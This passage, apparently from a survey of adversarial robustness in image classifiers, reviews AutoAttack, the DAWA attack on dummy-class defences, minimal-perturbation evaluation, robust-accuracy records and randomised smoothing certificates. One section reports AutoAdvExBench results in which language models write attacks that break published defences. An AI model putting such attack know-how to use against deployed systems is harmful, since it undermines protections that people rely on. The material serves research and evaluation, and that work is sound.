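| MeanSparse, added to a RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Examples transferred from the model it was based on |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and BPDA is the natural way to attack such a step. Stable Neural ODE showed one of the warning signs, because images computed on a different model caused errors that the direct attack had missed. AutoAttack therefore seems reliable for testing ordinary adversarial training, but it is only a first test for more elaborate defences.

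### Attacks that lowered reported scores in 2026

A recent defence shows how a model can score well because the standard attack has the wrong objective. The defence gives every real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class model has twenty outputs. During training, the developer steers adversarial examples of dogs towards "dummy dog". At test time, the system treats "dummy dog" as "dog", so the answer is still correct.

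Suppose a picture has logits of 6 for "dog", 1 for "dummy dog" and 2 for "cat" (the numbers are invented). A standard attack is designed to push any other logit above the one for "dog", and the dummy's is usually the easiest to push. The attack might change the logits to 3 for "dog", 5 for "dummy dog" and 4 for "cat". This meets the attack's objective, but the system still answers "dog" because it counts "dummy dog" as "dog".

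*Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, by Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), introduces an attack that lowers both logits at once, giving more weight to whichever needs it. In the example, an attacker who got "dummy dog" down to 3.5 as well would make the system answer "cat". On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a leading defence of this kind has 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack but 29.52% under DAWA. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the defence has usable gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop, so RobustBench's admission rules alone would not have exposed the problem.

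In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) looked for a stronger general-purpose test. They object that AutoAttack measures accuracy at a single perturbation limit, although one model can be more accurate than another at a small limit and less accurate at a larger one. Their method looks for the smallest perturbation that fools the model on each image. A single run then gives robust accuracy at every limit, because the model counts as robust on an image at a limit of, say, 4/255 if the smallest perturbation found for that image is larger.

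Combinations of attacks chosen on 17 models were tested on 13 others. With up to 12,000 passes through the model per image, they matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under the l_1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes), on 12 under l_2 and on 10 under l_infinity. Changing the limit also moved 17 of the 20 defences by at least five places in the rankings under l_2 on CIFAR-10.

These results cast only limited doubt on published l_infinity scores. Scionis and colleagues score an attack by how closely it matches the best results from their whole pool of attacks, where 100% is a perfect match. Under l_infinity, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 test models, and the new combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. The comparison slightly favours the new combination, because its attacks come from the pool used as the standard and AutoAttack is not in that pool. For conventional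 defences, the attacks known in 2026 thus mostly give similar estimates of l_infinity robustness. AutoAttack left more room for improvement under l_2, where its lowest score was 93.7%.

### Can language models break defences by themselves?

If software could design adaptive attacks, testers could run one against every new defence. AutoAdvExBench measures how close language models are to doing this. The model receives a defence's paper and code and has to write a program that produces adversarial images against it. Scoring is simple because a computer can count the images that the defended classifier gets wrong.

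Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark by narrowing 612,495 papers down to 211 that described distinct defences with public code. They could get only 46 of these to run, mostly because the rest depended on outdated libraries or lacked instructions. This suggests that outsiders could not easily check most published defences. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations, and the researchers added 24 defences from a teaching course, in which experts had rewritten published methods to make the code easy to analyse.

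In the first results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, broke 75% of the teaching versions but only 13% of the real defences. The best system on the real defences broke 21%. The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added newer models.

| System | Teaching versions broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
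| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest combination of systems | 87% | 37% |

The two Claude models did about equally well on clean code, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defences. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with messy research code, which takes software engineering skill as much as insight into defences.

Some of the defences had already been broken in published papers, which the models might have seen in training. Carlini and colleagues think this mattered little, because success rates hardly improved even when they gave a model the relevant attack paper. They also caution that a successful attack in the benchmark doesn't prove a defence is broken, since they may have run the defence with poor settings. No results for later models appear to have been published, so the 2025 figures probably understate what current models could do.

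### How robust are the best models?

The table compares ordinary accuracy with robust accuracy for several models. The CIFAR-10 figures come from RobustBench, and the ImageNet average comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Model | l_infinity limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
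| CIFAR-10, best entry | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 defended models | 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% |
| ImageNet, very large vision transformer | 4/255 | About 84% | About 71% |

The last row describes a model from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, which applied adversarial training to a much larger network and the web-scale image collection DataComp-1B. The previous ImageNet record was just under 60%. The perturbation limit for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

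Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 has come from larger networks and more training images, many of them generated by other models. One group trained three networks of increasing size with the same 100 million generated images and got robust accuracies of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10%. The best entry combines a still larger network with 300 million generated images.

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained that entry in 2024, also studied how robust accuracy grows with network size and data. Their curves level off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take an impractical amount of computation. They estimated that people would also score about 90% on these attack images, because some perturbations within the limit change what the picture shows. If so, part of the gap below 100% comes from images whose original label is no longer correct. The best model is still about 16 points below the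 predicted 90%, and that prediction is uncertain because it extends far beyond the measured models.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on ordinary images, and Bunzel argues that papers on defences tend to obscure by how much. Compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, defended models lost an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet under l_infinity limits. On CIFAR-100, which has similar small images but 100 classes, they lost 14.0 points. Bunzel also compares them with the best ordinary models of any design. That gap is larger, but it partly reflects differences in architecture and data.

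Whether a defence is worth the accuracy it loses on clean images depends on how often an attacker is present. By Goodfellow's weighting of accuracy on clean and attacked images, the best CIFAR-10 entry beats the undefended model in the table if attackers supply at least 1.5% of the images. It beats the best ordinary classifier, whose accuracy Bunzel puts at 99.5%, if attackers supply more than about 7.3% and that classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Both thresholds assume attackers who stay within 8/255.

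### Guarantees from random noise

Attacks give only an upper limit on a model's robust accuracy, but the proof behind a certified defence gives a lower limit too. One certified CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, and AutoAttack reduces the model's accuracy to 32.64%. Its true robust accuracy on the test set must therefore lie between those figures, whatever the attack. However, it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

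Randomised smoothing is a certification method that also works for large networks. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with an l_2 norm below

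R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the system's answer. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 and p of at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is at least 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

The formula comes from asking how much a perturbation could reduce p. The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture, and a perturbation of length r moves the whole cloud by r. The top label loses the most if its region ends at a flat boundary directly across the attacker's path. In that worst case, its probability falls to

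Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

If the top label's probability starts at 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.3 can reduce it to 0.75 at worst, and one of length 0.64 can reduce it to one half. Under any shorter perturbation, the top label keeps a majority and the answer can't change. The argument requires no assumptions about the network or the attacker's method, so it holds even against an attacker who knows all the parameters and has unlimited computing power.

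The defender can only estimate p from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate relies on a cautious lower bound and has a small, stated chance of being wrong. Each picture may need thousands of classifications. The network must also recognise pictures through heavy noise, which lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. More noise allows a larger radius for the same p but makes a high p harder to achieve. Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet classifier that was both correct and certified at radius 0.5 on 49% of test images.

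A certified radius of 0.64 is too small to cover many of the attackers in the earlier sections. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, it allows one pixel value to change by 0.64, or every value to change by about 0.4/255, which is less than half the smallest 8-bit step. On the smaller CIFAR-10 images, it covers l_infinity changes up to about 2.9/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

Stickers, patches and spectacle frames usually exceed the certified radius by a wide margin because they change many pixels a lot. Most small shifts and rotations of a picture also exceed it by a wide margin. The guarantee covers only changes to an original image, so it doesn't apply when a spammer composes an image from scratch. It also ensures only that the label will stay the same, even if that label is wrong. An attacker who can choose the starting picture can look for one that the system already misreads.
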